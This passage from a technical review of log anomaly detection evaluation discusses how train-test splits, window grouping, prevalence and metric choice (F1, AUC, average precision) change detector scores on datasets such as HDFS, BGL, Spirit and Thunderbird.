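Labels did make a large difference. The deep detectors DeepLog and Logs2Graphs and a one-class SVM all train on normal logs only, and all three were significantly less accurate than the supervised models. An operator choosing a detector would therefore probably gain more from a set of labelled anomalies than from a bigger network.

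### Which information the detectors use

Wu and colleagues built a transformer whose inputs they could switch on and off, and tested it on HDFS, BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird. Without position information, a transformer ignores the order of messages in a session, so comparing results with and without this information shows how much order matters.

Adding message order barely improved F1, which rose from 0.995 to 0.996 on HDFS and from 0.993 to 0.994 on BGL but fell from 0.992 to 0.986 on Thunderbird. The largest gain was on Spirit, where the printed F1 rose from 0.971 to 0.976, although the precision and recall printed alongside the 0.971 imply an F1 of 0.944. Adding the time between messages did not help on any of the four datasets and usually made the results slightly worse.

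The meaning of the messages matters more. When Wu and colleagues replaced each template's meaning with a random vector, so that the model could use only which templates occurred, F1 stayed at 0.996 on HDFS but fell to 0.919 on BGL and 0.868 on Spirit. These scores are still high, which supports the view of Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger that the presence of certain messages is enough to identify most anomalies.

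A model cannot gain from order on data where order is unrelated to the labels, but order and timing may still help find faults in other data. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for new datasets with other kinds of anomaly.

### Where simple detectors fall short

The same study contains some of the best evidence against simple detectors. Wu and colleagues cut the supercomputer logs into windows of random length, between 128 and 512 messages, and trained on earlier logs. They tuned three simple models that took count vectors as input: k-nearest neighbours (which labels a window by the most similar training windows), a decision tree and a small neural network. On BGL, k-nearest neighbours scored 0.524 and the other two each scored 0.612, while the transformer scored 0.915 without using the words in the messages. The decision tree caught 99.5% of the anomalous windows, but more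 than half of its alarms were false.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the varying lengths make detection harder for simple models, because longer windows have larger counts. That can't be the full explanation, because Spirit and Thunderbird had the same range of lengths and the decision tree still beat the transformer, with 0.981 against 0.951 on Spirit and 0.990 against 0.973 on Thunderbird. New messages late in the BGL log may be part of the explanation, since a count vector made from the training templates has no place for them.

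The most direct disagreement comes from Wittkopp and colleagues, who sorted the anomalies in Thunderbird, Spirit and BGL into types and trained five unsupervised detectors on each dataset. The deep detectors did better than the data-mining ones on every type, with the largest lead on contextual anomalies. The most common type was the easiest to detect.

This shows that deep models have some advantage, but it is compatible with the finding in Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger's review that at least one simple technique, though not necessarily every one, scores high on each dataset. The deep models' biggest advantage may also have little effect on an overall score. The unseen-template rule missed only 166 lines in BGL, which suggests that the dataset has very few contextual anomalies, if these are defined as tagged lines whose wording also occurs in normal logs.

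The harder problem for an operator is choosing which simple detector to use. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* compares four fast detectors on seven datasets, varying how messages are represented and how the data is prepared, for 672 set-ups in all. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over all set-ups, AUC was 0.845 on HDFS, 0.658 on BGL and 0.466 on Spirit.

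One of the four detectors is close to the BGL rule and counts terms that did not occur in training. When trained on clean data, it did very well on Spirit, Thunderbird and Liberty. On HDFS it did worse than the other three detectors. When the training data contained anomalies, its AUC was typically 0.5, because the terms that would have revealed anomalies had already occurred in training.

No detector, message format or way of preparing the data was best on every dataset, and the choice of dataset mattered more than any of them. The study recommends finding a published dataset that resembles one's own logs and copying what worked there. An operator whose logs resemble none of them has to experiment, which is difficult without labelled anomalies. The experiments would at least be quick, since the fastest set-up on BGL takes about 47 seconds to prepare the data and under four seconds to train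 and test.

### Harder and better-documented data

A dataset can be hard because its anomalies are subtle or because its labels are poor, and only the first kind of difficulty is useful. OpenStack is hard because of its labels. Ali and colleagues left it out because only four of its 2,069 sequences contain injected anomalies and because, according to the review, 98.5% of the sequences overlap between the normal and anomalous classes. No detector can separate identical sequences that have different labels. A corrected version of the dataset came out in 2023.

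The review recommends ADFA-LD, from the Australian Defence Force Academy, because its anomalies are more complex than those in HDFS, Hadoop, BGL or Thunderbird. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, during normal use and during attacks. An attacker's program uses much the same calls as any other, so flagging events that were not seen in training should help less. However, the public version replaces each call with a number, so detectors that rely on the meaning of words cannot use it, which is why Ali and colleagues could not include it.

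Fault injection offers better labels. Engineers break a system on purpose and record what it logs, so they know what went wrong and when. Several such datasets are now available:

| Dataset | System and faults | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | Two data-processing jobs; machine shutdowns, network disconnections, full disks | 978 runs, 811 anomalous |
| F-dataset | OpenStack; 16 types of API error | 1,640 runs, 451 anomalous |
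| Hades | Apache Spark, a data-processing engine | 1,048,575 lines, 575 anomalous |
| LO2Token | Login-token service of a microservice system; 53 kinds of erroneous request | 93,258 log files, 91,531 anomalous |

*ClusterLog* (2023) created another dataset for Lustre, a file system for supercomputers, because no public data existed for such systems. It treated everything logged before a fault as normal. Experts then reviewed the messages logged afterwards and labelled those relevant to the injected fault. Such labels come much closer than BGL's tags to linking a message with its cause.

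Engineers choose the faults in these datasets, and a machine that someone switched off may be easier to detect than a slowly failing disk. The anomalous lines in Hades fill only 56 windows of 300 lines, so a test on a fifth of those windows would include about 11 anomalies. The Hades file may also be cut off, because its line count is exactly the number of rows that fit under a header in an Excel sheet.

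F1 scores on the Hadoop dataset can be misleading because most of its runs are anomalous. With 811 anomalous runs out of 978, a program that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.907. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* groups the same logs into 54 sequences, 43 of them anomalous, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.887. The paper's detectors average 0.884, slightly below that. Their mean AUC of 0.645 better reflects how much they learned.

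The unseen-term approach fails on LO2Token for a different reason. The lines that mark an erroneous run also appear in normal runs, but less often, so a detector has to count them. The four fast detectors averaged an AUC of 0.616 on a balanced sample. Even with thresholds chosen using the labels, their mean F1 was 0.698, only slightly above the 0.667 that comes from flagging everything. In the original study of the data, a decision tree trained on labelled runs averaged an F1 of 0.980 on this service, so the dataset's difficulty depends heavily on whether a detector has labelled faults to learn from.

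## How the split between training and test data changes the score

On data as repetitive as HDFS, a detector can score well by recognising patterns from its training data. How many it recognises depends on how researchers split the data. If the training data includes information the detector would not have in real use, the test has leakage, and the score will probably be too high. Shuffling the log windows before splitting them can easily cause leakage.

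For example, a machine might produce ten hours of logs in which a disk reports errors in hours 4 to 6 and a software update adds a harmless new message from hour 9 onwards.

| Hour | What the log contains | Chronological split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Routine messages | Train | Train |
| 4 | Disk errors | Train | Train |
| 5 | Disk errors | Train | **Test** |
| 6 | Disk errors | Train | Train |
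| 7–8 | Routine messages | Train | Train |
| 9 | New harmless message | **Test** | Train |
| 10 | New harmless message | **Test** | **Test** |

With the chronological split, the detector first encounters the new message in the test data, as it would in production. With the random split, it has already trained on the message in hour 9 before it is tested on hour 10. It has also trained on hours 4 and 6 before it is tested on hour 5, which contains the same disk errors.

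*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a study of attacks on electricity networks, calls these effects "adjacency leakage" and drift. Adjacency leakage is training on near-copies from neighbouring windows, as with the disk errors. Drift is a change in the data over time, as with the update, and a random split hides it.

### The same detectors under two splits

Le and Zhang showed the problem clearly when they retested five detectors in 2022. They compared random and chronological splits on three of their four datasets, all except HDFS. They cut the logs into one-hour windows, trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest and averaged five runs. The F1 scores below list the random split first.

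| | BGL | Spirit | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 → 0.426 | 0.929 → 0.609 | 0.369 → 0.333 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 → 0.483 | 0.937 → 0.609 | 0.371 → 0.371 |
| PLELog | 0.949 → 0.744 | 0.965 → 0.841 | 0.414 → 0.400 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 → 0.967 | 0.986 → 0.949 | 0.941 → 0.947 |
| CNN | 0.978 → 0.908 | 1.000 → 0.993 | 0.933 → 0.941 |

DeepLog's lower score on BGL in the chronological test comes entirely from false alarms. Based on the published rates, it wrongly flagged about 6 of 593 normal hours (1%) in the random test and about 456 of 810 (56%) in the chronological one. It still caught 169 of the 171 anomalous hours in the chronological test. An operator who relied on the random test would have expected far fewer false alarms than DeepLog produced.

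Le and Zhang attribute the drop to new log templates, which DeepLog always flags as anomalies. A random split raises its score by putting later templates in the training data. LogRobust and the CNN were trained on labelled anomalies and used the meaning of the words in log messages. Their scores fell much less.

The scores in the Thunderbird column are weak evidence because the test sets had only about 40 windows each, six of them anomalous in the random split and eight in the chronological one. One misclassified window therefore changes the score noticeably. In the chronological test, DeepLog flagged every window as anomalous.

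Sedláček's later master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Srovnání metod pro detekci anomálií v log datech* (2025), ran supervised and unsupervised detectors through a common pipeline on HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. Scores were again lower on data in sequence than on shuffled data, and they varied much more.

### Supervised detectors can lose as much

Xiao and colleagues found large losses in models that all learn from labels, so LogRobust's small loss does not show that labelled training data protects a detector. They tested six configurations with the same settings, using five random seeds per test. Four are the count classifiers and the LSTM already mentioned, and the other two classify the average meaning of the templates in a session or window.

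For HDFS, Xiao and colleagues used a group-disjoint split. They put all sessions with the same count vector on the same side, so no test session had a count vector that appeared in the training data. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the 100-line windows and tested on the last 30%. They saved the parser's state at the cutoff, when it contained 1,524 templates. Another 1,222 appeared later, and the count and order models received all of those as one "unknown" item.

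These are the mean average precision scores:

| Input and model | HDFS, random | HDFS, group-disjoint | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Meaning, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
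| Meaning, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

A random ordering of the chronological BGL windows would score about 0.10, so the weakest model there did only twice as well as chance.

The best method also changed with the split. Logistic regression on counts ranked next to last on the random HDFS split and first on the group-disjoint split. Its lead there is uncertain, because its scores had a standard deviation of 0.103 across the five runs and the runner-up's had a standard deviation of 0.227. XGBoost on semantic features has a firmer lead in the chronological BGL test, at 0.228 with a standard deviation of 0.086.

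Changing the split can harm a detector's alarms more than its rankings. On HDFS, XGBoost trained on the meaning of log messages still ranked logs with an average precision of 0.624 in the group-disjoint test, but the F1 of its alarms fell from 0.998 to 0.318. Xiao and colleagues had set the alarm threshold on validation data (part of the training data held back for such choices), and that threshold evidently did not suit the new patterns.

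The two studies still differ on how far a supervised detector's score falls on BGL. With 100-line windows in time order, LogRobust had an F1 of 0.810 in Le and Zhang's tests, while the best of Xiao and colleagues' six models reached 0.492. One likely reason is that LogRobust takes its word vectors from public text, so it has vectors for words that have not yet appeared in the log, whereas Xiao and colleagues learned their vectors only from the templates known at the cutoff.

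### What a group-disjoint split measures

A group-disjoint test is harder than real use, because most HDFS sessions in service would repeat a familiar pattern. The split also changes the mix of sessions. Across the five assignments, the test set held between 13% and 31% of all sessions, and between 2.5% and 7.0% of the test sessions were anomalous. If a single count vector covers more than half of all sessions, as it does in the log-dataset repository's version of HDFS, that vector must have been in the training set every time. The scores therefore exclude the detectors' results on the most common kind of normal session.

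Splitting HDFS by time alone makes little difference to the score. In the chronological split that Yang and colleagues used, only one template in the test data was missing from the training data, and LogRobust scored 0.998. The losses in the group-disjoint test therefore reflect unfamiliar patterns rather than the passage of time.

The right split depends on what the score is for. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) makes this argument about a well-known archive of 128 time-series datasets, 41 of which have test data that is not independent of the training data. Recognising a known individual in a new recording and classifying an individual nobody has recorded before are different tasks, and each needs its own split. Similarly, operators would want scores from both a random split of HDFS, which estimates how a detector would do if future sessions looked like past ones, and a group-disjoint split,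 which estimates how it would handle behaviour absent from the training data.

### One cutoff is one sample

A chronological split has a weakness of its own, which is that the result depends on where the cut falls. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the BGL test at four successive cutoffs, each time training on everything before the cutoff and testing on the next 10% of the windows. These rolling cutoffs gave the following average precision:

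| Training data | Test data | Anomalous test windows | Counts, XGBoost | Order, LSTM | Meaning, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 50–60% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.475 | 0.838 |
| First 60% | 60–70% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.201 | 0.663 |
| First 70% | 70–80% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.760 |
| First 80% | 80–90% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.273 | 0.776 |

XGBoost trained on log event counts scored higher than XGBoost trained on the meaning of log messages at the earliest of the four cutoffs between training and test data, but lower at the other three. Testing only at the earliest cutoff would therefore have favored the model that did worse at the later ones.

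More training data did not reliably raise the score. XGBoost on counts scored 0.902 when trained on half of the log and 0.332 when trained on four fifths of it. The earliest test period must have been unusually easy, because the model scored high there even though anomalies were rarest, and rarity by itself tends to lower average precision.

Repeating the training with new random seeds would not have revealed this variation. XGBoost on counts gave identical results in all five runs at every cutoff, but its score varied by 0.57 between periods.

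### Window length and sessions

The way researchers group log lines into windows can change the score as much as the way they split the data. Le and Zhang repeated their chronological tests with windows of 20, 100 and 200 lines and of half an hour. On BGL, LogRobust's F1 was 0.753 with 20-line windows and 0.967 with one-hour windows. On Spirit, PLELog's F1 was 0.511 with 100-line windows and 0.225 with 200-line windows. The ranking of the detectors also changed. PLELog led on BGL with 200-line windows, scoring 0.853, but was well behind LogRobust and the CNN with one-hour windows.

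A detector's score can rise with longer windows even when detection does not improve. On BGL, DeepLog detected 98.8% of the anomalous windows at both 100 lines and one hour. It correctly classified 53% of the normal windows at 100 lines, but only 43.7% at one hour. Its F1 still rose from 0.28 to 0.43, because the anomalous share of the test windows doubled from 8.7% to 17.4%.

When BGL was grouped into sessions by node, all five detectors reached an F1 of at least 0.994, and LogRobust and the CNN scored 1.0. About 45% of these sessions were anomalous. Le and Zhang suggest that messages from the same node are more closely related, which gives the detectors more to learn from.

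Le and Zhang's BGL session test differed from their window-length tests in how the data was split as well as how it was grouped. They recommended chronological splits and used them for the window-length tests, but their list of test sets describes the session test as random. Yang and colleagues also grouped BGL by node, cut each node's messages into pieces of at most 120 lines, and split the pieces in time order. LogRobust still scored 0.999, but DeepLog scored below 0.28, compared with 0.998 in Le and Zhang's session test. The random split therefore probably contributed more to DeepLog's near-perfect score than grouping by session did.

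Whole-node sessions would also be of little use for live monitoring. The 69,252 sessions average 68 lines each, which accounts for almost every line in the log, so each session seems to contain everything one node wrote in seven months. Le and Zhang judged each session only after it ended, which on BGL would mean waiting for the end of the log.

### How much of the drop is leakage

Besides reducing leakage, a chronological split takes the test data from a different period, with a different share of anomalies and a different vocabulary. Any of these differences could lower the score. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about their rolling cutoffs, which change all of these factors and the amount of training data at once.

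The objection holds for Le and Zhang's Spirit result. Their paper lists 41.3% of windows as anomalous in the random split's test set and 81.7% in the chronological one's, but these figures appear to be swapped, because the published precision and specificity fit only the other way round. After correcting for the swap, DeepLog was only slightly better than flagging every window in either test. Its F1 was 0.929 on the random split, where flagging everything would score 0.899, and 0.609 on the chronological split, where flagging everything would score 0.584. If DeepLog's recall and specificity had stayed the same and only the anomalous share had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.70, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the drop.

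In BGL, by contrast, the anomalous share of one-hour test windows was 17.9% in the random split and 17.4% in the chronological one, so prevalence can't explain why DeepLog's F1 halved. That leaves the test period and the new messages in it as possible explanations.

Yang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They drew three training sets of equal size from the early part of Spirit and tested plain PCA on the same later data each time. F1 was 0.738 when the training set lacked 404 of the templates in the test data, 0.872 when it lacked 311, and 0.935 when it lacked 283. Period and prevalence were the same in all three tests. However, three samples are few, and in the same paper PCA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.080 across ten random samples of this size, so some of the difference in F1 may have other causes.

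The number of new templates does not determine the score by itself. In Yang and colleagues' data from the university network centre, 12 of the 23 templates never occurred in training, yet DeepLog scored 0.995. New messages presumably lower the score most when they appear in many normal windows.

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* tests the effect of shuffling separately and finds that it did not inflate the scores of four unsupervised detectors but did inflate those of a supervised model in the same set-up. In Le and Zhang's tests, the supervised detectors' scores had fallen the least. The results may be compatible, since most of the four unsupervised detectors weigh every term in an item and, unlike DeepLog, don't raise an alarm over a single unknown one. A supervised classifier can memorise the label of a recurring pattern, which raises its score when the data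 is shuffled. Together, the results don't support a general rule that leakage affects semi-supervised detectors but not supervised ones.

Whether drift counts as leakage is partly a matter of definition. An operator can ignore the distinction, because a random split overstates future performance in both cases. A researcher who wants to improve a detector does need to know the cause, and some designs can separate the possibilities:

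- *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* runs a shuffled test beside one that keeps blocks of consecutive windows together. Both let the detector train on later data, so the difference between them mostly reflects near-copies. Comparing the blocked test with a chronological one then gives an idea of the effect of drift.
- *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) trains a classifier on randomly divided network traffic and also on a split that keeps each recording whole. The gap measures how much the classifier gained from seeing parts of the same recording.
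- A log study could keep the test windows fixed and train on two equally large sets, one entirely earlier than the test and one that also includes later windows. Period and prevalence would then be the same in both tests. Neither Le and Zhang nor Xiao and colleagues did this.

Changing the split cannot fix a dataset whose classes were recorded separately. The smart-grid study reports that one of its own datasets has this flaw, so a detector trained on it might recognise the recording session instead of the attack. Fault-injection logs with one fault per run could have the same flaw.

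### Leakage that survives a chronological split

Information from the test data can still leak into a detector when all the training data comes from an earlier period. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several ways this happens. A sliding window can include data from both sides of the split, and researchers may scale the data using values from the whole dataset or set the alarm threshold on the test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes another leak, in which researchers save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on the test period.

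Unlabelled text from the test period can leak into training and raise a detector's score. When Xiao and colleagues learned their word vectors from all of BGL's templates, including those first seen after the cutoff, the average precision of XGBoost using those vectors rose from 0.676 to 0.796, even though the model had seen no test labels.

*LogSemFuse* (2026), which describes a detector that uses a large language model, limits leakage between training and test data by assigning each session as a whole to training, validation or test. On a dataset like HDFS, however, a test session could still be identical to a training session.

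### What a paper has to report

Readers often cannot tell which split a paper used. Le and Zhang say that the original DeepLog and LogRobust papers chose their training data by time, while Yang and colleagues cite both as examples of shuffling. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* notes that many studies do not report how they split their data.

Xiao and colleagues propose reporting four things alongside a score. For a random split, a paper should give the share of test patterns that also occur in training. For a chronological split, it should state the parser version and add results from at least one neighbouring period. If a detector trains on one system and runs on another, the paper should state which logs supplied the word vectors and word weights. This matters because a model that Xiao and colleagues trained on HDFS and tested on BGL averaged 0.191 without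 access to BGL's templates and 0.325 with access to their unlabelled text. The fourth item is the share of anomalies that people would find within a fixed review budget, and how much that share varies between runs.

To interpret the window results, a reader also needs to know the grouping rule and the share of the test set that is anomalous. Otherwise, the reader could mistake the difference between DeepLog's scores of 0.28 and 0.43 on BGL for an improvement in the detector.

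## Rare anomalies, false alarms and the choice of metric

When anomalies are rare, about two-thirds of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches every anomaly and correctly classifies 99.7% of normal windows. LogRobust had this result in one of Le and Zhang's tests on Thunderbird, with 100-line windows in time order. Only 27 of the 19,919 test windows were anomalous. LogRobust flagged all 27 and about 58 normal windows, so its precision was 27 ÷ 85, or 0.318.

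### From specificity to precision

Suppose a test has N windows, of which a share p are anomalous. A detector with recall r raises N·p·r correct alarms, and with specificity s it raises N·(1 − p)·(1 − s) false ones. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − s))

For LogRobust on Thunderbird this is 0.00136 ÷ (0.00136 + 0.00291), or 0.318. If recall and specificity stayed the same and only the prevalence changed, the precision would be:

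| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.974 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.776 | 0.3 |
| 0.136% (Thunderbird test) | 0.318 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.033 | 29 |

For half of a detector's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate must be about as low as the prevalence of anomalies. On this test, that means no more than 27 false alarms. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the limit is three.

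Whether 58 false alarms are too many depends on the volume of logs. The test period covers about 40 hours, so LogRobust raised roughly two alarms an hour, which one person could probably check. At the rate quoted earlier for Alibaba, 120 to 200 million lines an hour, the same specificity would produce about 3,500 to 5,800 false alarms an hour.

The other detectors made different trade-offs on the same windows. These counts are calculated from the published rates:

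| | Caught, of 27 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogAnomaly | about 26 | about 1,000 | 0.050 |
| LogRobust | 27 | 58 | 0.482 |
| PLELog | 19 | 4 | 0.760 |
| CNN | 18 | 2 | 0.766 |

LogAnomaly raised a thousand false alarms despite a specificity of 0.950. The CNN has the best F1 although it missed a third of the anomalies, because F1 weights missed anomalies and false alarms equally. LogRobust is the better choice for an operator who would rather read 58 harmless windows than miss nine anomalies.

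Newer detectors have done better. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026) quotes a precision and recall of 0.966 for LogLLM, a detector built on a large language model, on a similar Thunderbird test. Those figures would be consistent with catching 28 of 29 anomalous windows and raising one false alarm. Good precision is therefore possible when anomalies are rare, but it requires very high specificity.

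The same arithmetic is well known in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even an accurate intrusion detector produces mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so even a correct match can waste an analyst's time.

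*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a measure of analyst overload, the share of alerts on which analysts never reach a decision. Tests on public log datasets cannot measure this because no analysts review the alerts.

### How F1 flatters a useless detector

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so

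F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.003 at the prevalence of the Thunderbird test above, 0.333 when 20% of windows are anomalous, and 0.889 when 80% are. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the prevalence is also reported.

In the chronological Thunderbird test with one-hour windows, DeepLog flagged all 40 windows. Only 8 were anomalous, so its recall was 1 and its precision 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.333. LogAnomaly's F1 of 0.371 is hardly better, because it flagged 27 of the 32 normal windows.

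Tuning a detector for F1 can produce this behaviour. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every item the same score. If a of the n items are anomalous and the classifier flags c items, its expected F1 is 2c(a/n) ÷ (a + c). This grows with c, so flagging all n items gives the highest expected F1, however rare the anomalies are.

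Lipton and colleagues also prove that, when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. A strong detector with a best F1 of 0.9 should therefore flag windows with at least a 45% chance of being anomalous, while a weak one with a best F1 of 0.3 should flag anything above 15%. Researchers who pick the threshold by F1, as Xiao and colleagues do on validation data, may make a weak detector raise alarms at lower probabilities than a strong one.

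The precision formula can also be turned round to check a published table. If P is the precision, then

p = P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + r(1 − P))

DeepLog's scores on Spirit show that Le and Zhang swapped the prevalences of the chronological and random splits, and a result with the AEL parser confirms it. With that parser, DeepLog had a specificity of 0 on the chronological split, so it flagged every window and its precision must equal the prevalence. Its precision was 0.413, which matches the test set that the paper lists as random, where 71 of 172 hours were anomalous.

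Le and Zhang recommend reporting specificity alongside F1. Specificity is zero for a detector that flags everything, but when anomalies are rare it can make a detector look better than it is, as with LogRobust's specificity of 0.997.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also hides the number of false alarms, because it is built from rates. LogAnomaly's one published threshold on the 100-line Thunderbird windows corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96, although about 97% of its alarms were false. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) does find that random guessing averages an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, which makes the measure easy to compare across datasets.

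Average precision reflects false alarms even when anomalies are rare. Random guessing scores roughly the proportion of anomalies in the data, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than chance when 25% of the data is anomalous but far better than chance when 0.1% is.

### Small test sets

A test with only eight anomalies can expose a terrible detector but can't establish that a detector is good. In the one-hour Thunderbird test, the CNN caught all eight anomalous windows and raised one false alarm, which lowered its precision from 1.0 to 0.889. Its perfect recall is also weak evidence, because a detector that misses 30% of anomalies would still catch all eight about 6% of the time if each anomaly were an independent trial.

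Talukdar and colleagues measure this uncertainty for LogCDM, a compact detector that combines a small transformer with a comparison of how messages follow one another. They use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set at random to see how much the score varies. On randomly split HDFS, with 3,367 anomalies in the test set, the 95% interval for F1 is 0.984 ± 0.003. On Thunderbird it is 0.850 ± 0.075. NeuralLog's score of 0.857 falls within the Thunderbird interval, so they do not treat LogCDM as worse.

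Retraining the model with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.028 on Thunderbird. Papers that report only the standard deviation across seeds leave out the uncertainty from testing on few anomalies. Even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, because resampling single windows treats them as independent, while anomalous windows often come from the same burst.

### Making anomalies rarer on purpose

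Le and Zhang tested the effect of prevalence directly by randomly removing normal or anomalous sessions until anomalies made up a chosen share of the data. These are LogRobust's results on HDFS:

| Prevalence | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.999 | 0.513 |
| 0.5% | 0.673 | 0.646 | 0.998 | 0.659 |
| 1% | 0.794 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.885 |
| 5% | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.962 |
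| 10% | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| 15% | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.982 |

Part of the rise in F1 from 0.513 to 0.982 came from the larger share of anomalies in the data. As that share went from 1% to 15%, recall hardly changed and specificity got slightly worse. F1 still rose by almost 0.1 because there were more anomalies for each false alarm, not because the detector improved.

LogRobust did get worse at detecting anomalies when they made up less than 1% of sessions, probably because it had too few anomalous examples to learn from. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it missed about half of the anomalies. If it had caught them all with the same number of false alarms, its F1 would have been about 0.81. If Le and Zhang kept all the normal sessions, the training data had about 450 anomalous sessions at 0.1%, compared with 13,521 in the full dataset. An operator with rare faults would face both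 problems.

In the BGL half of the experiment, the scores for both DeepLog and LogRobust in the 0.1% column imply that about 8% of the test windows were anomalous. Perhaps only the training data matched the stated prevalence. The BGL results are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would perform when 0.1% of windows are anomalous.

### Scoring by node and hour

Prevalence also depends on what researchers count. Oliner and colleagues tried several ways of scoring detectors on the supercomputer logs and found that most of them gave high scores for finding bursts, in which one fault writes thousands of messages. Many naive algorithms looked nearly perfect under those measures.

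The evaluation scores detectors by nodehour. A detector ranks the nodehours from most to least suspicious, and the top k count as alarms. An alarm is correct if its nodehour contains at least one tagged line, so a nodehour with one tagged line counts the same as one with 60,000.

The disk message that occurs almost four million times makes up 52% of the lines in the ten alert categories added in 2008. A detector that found only this message would have a recall of 0.52 on those categories if researchers counted lines, but about 0.01 if they counted nodehours. The second figure counts a nodehour once for each category it contains.

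Spirit is the most extreme dataset. About 63% of its lines have alert tags, but only 0.2% of its nodehours contain one. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.77 when scored by line and 0.004 when scored by nodehour.

Nodehours also give operators less to read. An average nodehour on Thunderbird has about 14 lines, compared with nearly 48,000 in an hour of the whole system's log, although nodehours with bursts are far longer. Oliner and colleagues chose nodehours because many administrators already divide their logs by machine and time.

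The measure still doesn't count faults. One disk that reports errors for ten hours counts as ten correct nodehours, and one network problem that affects 100 machines counts as 100.

### What people find within a review budget

An operator with time to check 100 windows a day wants to know how many real problems those 100 will contain. Xiao and colleagues answer a version of this question by ranking all windows or sessions and computing precision and recall for the top 1% and 5%. The two numbers are linked:

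recall = precision × budget ÷ prevalence

The budget therefore limits recall. If 10.1% of BGL windows are anomalous, even a perfect ranking puts only 9.9% of the anomalies in the top 1% of windows. The results below come from detectors trained on one system and run on the other, with access to the second system's unlabelled templates.

| Test data | Budget | Precision | Recall | Highest possible recall |
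|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 1% | 0.446 | 0.044 | 0.099 |
| BGL | 5% | 0.318 | 0.157 | 0.495 |
| HDFS | 1% | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.341 |
| HDFS | 5% | 0.129 | 0.221 | 1.000 |

The recall of 0.044 is almost half the maximum the budget allows, and the precision is more than four times what random picks would achieve. The results were unstable, however. For the 1% budget on HDFS, the standard deviation of precision across five runs was 0.233, which is larger than the mean.

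Tied scores complicate the calculation. A detector that works from counts must give the same score to every HDFS session with the same count vector, so the review budget can run out partway through a large group of tied sessions. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that the reviewer picks at random within the group.

Suppose a reviewer has a budget of 100 sessions, and 80 sessions score above a tied group of 50. Sixty of the 80 are anomalous, as are 10 of the 50. The reviewer can review 20 of the tied sessions and can expect to find 20 × 10/50 = 4 more anomalies, so the expected precision is (60 + 4)/100 = 0.64. If the software took the tied sessions in file order, the precision could be anything from 0.60 to 0.70, depending on how the file was sorted.

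A percentage budget can still be unrealistic. At Alibaba's volume, 1% of 100-line windows would be 12,000 to 20,000 windows an hour. The ranking also covers the whole test period, whereas an operator has to decide about each window before seeing the later ones.

Some papers express the budget as a false-positive rate. *NLLog* (2026), which describes a detector that rewrites logs in ordinary language, reports a recall of 99.69% on BGL within a 2% limit. The number of false alarms this limit allows depends on how many normal samples are tested. On the 100-line Thunderbird test, it would allow 398 false alarms for 27 anomalies.

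### How early an alarm comes

Le and Zhang measured how early a detector flags an anomalous window by counting the messages it reads first. DeepLog was the fastest, reading an average of 14.3 messages in 100-line windows and 90.6 in half-hour windows. In one anomalous BGL window, DeepLog raised its alarm after 11 messages and PLELog after 64.

This measure favours detectors that raise alarms too easily. With 100-line windows on BGL, DeepLog also flagged 47% of the normal windows, so harmless messages before the tagged line may have triggered some of its early alarms. A program that raised an alarm at the first message of every window would beat all five detectors. The count also starts at an arbitrary window boundary, so it doesn't show how much time an operator has before a failure.

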